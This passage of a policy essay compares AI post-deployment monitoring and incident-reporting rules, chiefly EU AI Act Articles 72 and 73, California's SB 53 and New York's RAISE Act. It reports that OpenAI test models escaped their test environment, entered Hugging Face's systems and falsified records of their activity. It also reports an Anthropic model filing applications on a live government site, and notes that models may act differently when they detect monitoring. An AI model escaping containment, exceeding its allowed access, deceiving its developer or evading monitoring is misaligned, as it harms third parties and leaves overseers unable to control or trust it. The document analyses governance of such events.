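In practice, though, the monitoring duty has little effect yet. The postponed sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, the requirements against which a provider must judge its system, and the deployers' own duty to monitor systems and inform providers. A separate grace period exempts most systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. An authority would therefore struggle to enforce Article 72 against the seller of a hiring tool before December 2027, and perhaps afterwards if the tool was already on sale. The exemption is odd for a monitoring rule, because drift can make a system worse without any change to its design.

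### Industry's objections and the replies

Not every industry group opposed continuing duties. BSA wanted companies to repeat their impact assessments every year after launch and update them whenever a system's purpose or type of input changed materially. Routine updates to a system would not require a new assessment. BSA wanted deployers to do the monitoring, since a developer usually cannot see how its customers use a product. Besides citing cost and the lack of standards, BSA objected to outside scrutiny because an auditor might need trade secrets or consumers' personal data, and because companies would examine themselves less frankly if they had to publish the results. The point about frankness is reasonable, because lawyers tend to soften any document that a plaintiff might read. But under BSA's plan, regulators would see an assessment only if they asked for it during an investigation,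 when they would already suspect a problem.

Others doubted that new duties were necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability* (2023) calls for risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law, and Goodman lists the Chamber among commenters who thought voluntary commitments to independent evaluation would be enough. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public interest comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* argues that society already has accountability mechanisms that will apply to AI, and that NTIA should identify any sustained market failures. Hiring discrimination, for instance, was illegal long before employers used AI. But enforcing that law requires someone to notice that the software discriminates, which rejected applicants can seldom do.

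Cost is the most concrete objection to monitoring. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the draft AI Act, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These figures overstate the cost of monitoring, which is only one part of such a system. But a start-up with one product can't spread the expense over many products, as a large company can.

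The usual reply is that the duty should scale with the risk. Goodman favoured such tiers, and one commenter suggested a "baseline plus" approach, with basic duties for every system and more for dangerous ones. Article 72 also requires only proportionate monitoring. Scaling by risk answers the complaint about trivial uses better than the complaint about small companies, because a start-up's medical tool can harm a patient as much as a large company's can.

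Continuing duties also have precedents. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve told banks to monitor their models in use, compare predictions with outcomes and review each model at least once a year. Federal agencies have similar duties for their own AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), cites the continuous monitoring requirements in an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The memo requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, keep monitoring them and stop using any that do not meet its minimum practices, although agencies can grant waivers. The Trump administration opposes much AI regulation but kept these duties for the government's own systems, which suggests that it does not consider monitoring unworkable.

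Colorado's experience suggests that many companies object to continuing duties even when no outside auditor is involved. The state's 2024 AI act required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, much as BSA had proposed. Companies could assess themselves and would show the results to the attorney general only on request. Business groups still lobbied against the act, which Governor Jared Polis had signed with open reservations. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the act with a narrower law that relies on notices and explanations to the people affected and drops the annual assessments, so no company had to complete one under the original act. Industry pressure was probably an important cause of the change, but the Trump administration had also attacked the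 act.

### Evidence on monitoring in practice

For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary but said they lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. Many systems' outputs can't be checked against the correct answers until much later, if ever. A bank, for example, learns that a borrower has defaulted months after making the loan, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Records may also be scattered across several companies' computers, reading users' conversations can invade their privacy, and a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

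One participant said that customers had no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. If that is common, the market will supply too little monitoring, which is an argument for a legal duty to monitor. But the lack of agreed methods supports BSA's warning that auditors would have no common standard to apply. The report collects experts' opinions and does not measure how often monitoring fails. Its workshops took place in spring 2025, when AI agents were less capable than they are now.

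Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how much monitoring takes place. They took 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and used software to search the reports for signs that companies had followed nine provisions of European law and NIST's voluntary framework. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents. They classified 87.5% of these as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that came to light in other ways.

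That contrast comes largely from the scoring. Mumtaz and colleagues judged compliance with Article 72 by keywords about monitoring and by how the incident was discovered, so an incident caught by a company's own monitoring was likely to score well. They warn that 24 incidents is a small sample and that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in general, but they do not discuss this problem with the scoring. Their projection that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85% if more companies monitored their systems relies on the same comparison, so it deserves little weight.

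The 77.1% figure is also hard to interpret. A journalist covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention the software company's monitoring plan, so a keyword search could miss even an excellent plan. Article 72 applied to nobody before August 2026, and the database includes countries and kinds of system that the Act does not cover, so most of these companies were not violating Article 72. The sample leaves out most faults that companies found and fixed quietly, which makes internal monitoring look rarer than it is. To test whether monitoring reduces harm, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without it, using records of failures that the press did not report.

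## Incident reporting as a middle path

A legal duty to report failures would produce records of that kind. It would also burden companies less than an approval process, because it would apply only when something has gone wrong. Regulators would still learn how systems fail in real use, including failures that no tester thought to look for.

This combination appeals to people who disagree about most other AI rules. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends the state's 2025 law on the grounds that disclosure and incident reporting address demonstrated risks and leave companies room to experiment. GovAI, a research organisation that wants stronger rules, also builds on reporting duties in its September 2026 brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but proposes extending them a long way. NTIA only suggested an incident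 registry, but several legislatures have since made reporting compulsory.

### The argument and its precedents

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for what they call adverse event reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. They point out that a regulator can define a reportable event by its harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, without having to predict its cause. Pooled reports can also reveal a flaw that several companies' products share, which no company would recognise from its own cases. Companies pay for reporting only when an event occurs, and the paperwork can vary with the event's severity.

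Incident reporting has a long history in medicine and transport. Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Reports of vehicle defects go to the road safety regulator, and reports of aircraft accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board. Pilots can also report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which runs the scheme for the aviation regulator. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which makes it easier to admit a mistake that hurt nobody.

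Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that doctors and others often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with some vaccine reactions. Someone also has to read the reports, and estimates put the federal cybersecurity agency's costs for mandatory cyber-incident reporting in the billions of dollars over ten years. They therefore recommend starting with a narrowly defined set of harms and widening it through regular reviews, because broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

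They would consider exempting a developer from mandatory reports if it tested its product sufficiently before release and published a summary. This seems mistaken. Reports are most informative when a well-tested product fails, because they show what the tests missed.

### Four schemes compared

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU has separate schemes for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code of Practice for the most capable models is voluntary, but the AI Act requires their developers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

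| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No general duty to publish reports |
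| EU Code of Practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable police or safety agency | Reports exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary |
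| New York, RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but what triggers a report matters more than the deadline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that an earlier version of the RAISE Act had its own definition of a reportable incident, which the legislature replaced with California's. So New York will receive reports of the same few events, but sooner. Article 73 is broader in one important respect, because unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can count as a serious incident even if nobody is injured. But like Article 72, it will have little practical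 effect before December 2027.

### The OECD's monitor and common framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has taken a different approach that requires nothing of companies. Its AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find news articles about AI failures around the world and sort them by type and severity. This covers countries with no reporting law and companies that would rather not disclose their failures. But the monitor only finds failures that journalists write about, so its count can rise when the press becomes more interested in AI, even if the systems are no more dangerous.

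The OECD also published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Governments and companies can adopt it voluntarily. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the form covers whether an AI system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, how autonomous it was, and whether people misused it or relied on it too much. It also covers which groups the incident affected, such as children or businesses, whereas the European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems covers only users. If a French hospital and a Canadian bank answered the same questions, researchers could combine their records. However, the OECD's definition of an incident, like Article 73's, requires harm that has already happened, so it excludes near misses.

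### The Hugging Face incident

California's law had its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating internally had escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

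The wording of SB 53 largely explains this. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
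3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes "death or bodily injury".
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The intrusion does not meet the first or third definition, because both require death or injury and it did not physically hurt anyone. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight can count towards a catastrophic risk, but this one was far too small to meet the second definition.

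The fourth is harder to dismiss. Outside investigators found that the AI agents had falsified some records of their own activity, which looks like deception aimed at the developer. This happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the evaluation was not obviously "designed to elicit" deception. The state could still say that the deception did not demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, since the law provides no way to measure that. California's reading is defensible, but a regulator that wanted the report would have had an argument for demanding it.

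Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

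Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could also set the terms of the investigation. It let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of events, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Even so, the public would have learned much less without their report.

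### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company defines these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition would cover an intrusion like the one in July even if it caused no injury. The proposal would also turn a reporting duty into a monitoring duty that starts before release.

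Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, thinks regulation could give OpenAI an advantage. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he says smaller developers would have to pay for staff, technology and internal policies that OpenAI can more easily afford. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier about the cost of regulation to small companies. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary. His worry applies mainly to a future, broader law, since few start-ups can afford to train a model above SB 53's computing threshold.

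The same question about testing arises in Europe. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the July incident, according to GovAI, and the Code of Practice counts a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers OpenAI's test. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it meant the test to stay inside a simulated environment, but Hugging Face's systems were real. Euronews reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month.

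American officials have also started to ask for more. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents the same month. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. These were not yet law on 2 December, when *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that the governor would issue an order on new safety bills the following week.

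### What reports miss

High reporting thresholds exclude near misses, which often let people learn about a problem before it causes serious harm. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer notes that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report. But a model that made the same mistake while handling bank transfers could do serious harm.

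SB 53 also makes this gap slow to close. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, although Bommasani and colleagues had advised regular reviews of what counts as reportable.

A company can also report only the incidents it notices. Matias and Zhang write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers found similar incidents of their own that they had missed or not disclosed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that looks less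 carefully has fewer deadlines to meet. ARI, an advocacy group, adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. A law that requires reporting therefore needs to require monitoring too, as Article 72 of the EU's AI Act does.

Confidentiality is another limit. Developers and members of the public can file reports through a state portal, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The first is due on 1 January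 2027, according to the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Since the state did not consider the July intrusion reportable, that report need not include the year's best-known AI incident.

Even a full public list would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use each system and how many failures go unreported. The number of reports is roughly

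uses × failure rate × share of failures detected and reported

An example with invented figures shows how misleading a simple count can be.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 12 | 3 |
| Uses | 6 billion | 500 million |
| Reports per billion uses | 2 | 6 |
| Share of failures detected and reported | 80% | 20% |
| Actual failures per billion uses | 2.5 | 30 |

Company A filed four times as many reports, but Company B's product fails 12 times as often. A newspaper that ranked the two by number of reports would penalize Company A for looking harder for its own failures. Reports under SB 53 must include the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not the figures that would allow a fairer comparison.

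### Proposed remedies

GovAI's brief recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make plans to fix what went wrong, and regulators would check that they did. Governments would also test safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports promptly, much as the aviation scheme protects pilots. A safe harbour has to be narrow, or a careless company could report quickly to avoid responsibility for harm it should have prevented.

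Sidhu and colleagues focus on making reports more useful. They propose an initial report containing only what a company can reasonably know early on, such as which system was involved, how people were using it and roughly how much harm it did. Follow-up reports would keep the same identification number and add causes as investigators found them. The company would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and file in a format that computers can analyse. This would suit an event like the one at Hugging Face, where the first account was bound to be incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues also want monitoring records good enough to reconstruct the sequence of events. They leave open whether near misses should be reportable, since each extra category adds work for companies and the officials who read the reports.

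Neither of these plans does much for people harmed by a system whose developer sees no problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted June 2025) proposes letting anyone affected by a particular system report a bad experience. An administrator, which could be the company, a customer or an outside body, would pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. The proposal is modeled on vaccine safety monitoring, in which officials investigate if reports of a condition exceed its normal frequency. For example, hundreds of complaints about rejected loans can show which applicants a bank's software treats badly, though a single complaint shows little.

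Suppose 10,000 people, 2,000 of them from a minority group, apply for loans at a bank that uses software to decide who gets one. Afterwards, 180 people in the group and 220 others report an unfair refusal. Using the bank's records of who applied, an investigator can calculate that 9% of the group and 2.75% of everyone else filed a report, a ratio of about 3.3. If people in both groups are equally likely to report unfair treatment, members of the minority suffer it about 3.3 times as often. A greater willingness to complain could explain the whole difference only if they were about 3.3 times as likely to report unfair treatment. The reports cannot prove discrimination, but they would give an investigator good reason to examine the software. The method works less well when people do not know that software made the decision, or when a campaign floods the system with complaints.

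Matias and Zhang also want independent reporting to extend beyond frontier models, because agents built on cheap open models can now cause serious harm. Developers cannot monitor the copies of these models that other people run, so reports from the public and security researchers may be the only ones available.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a team that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 as a first step whose main purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. The team wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how officials should triage it. Several members, including Singer, also worked on the 2025 California report, so the team is partly reviewing a law that its own members helped shape. Their point about triage is still important, because a wider reporting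 duty could send the state many more reports, and a 72-hour deadline achieves little if officials take two months to open them.
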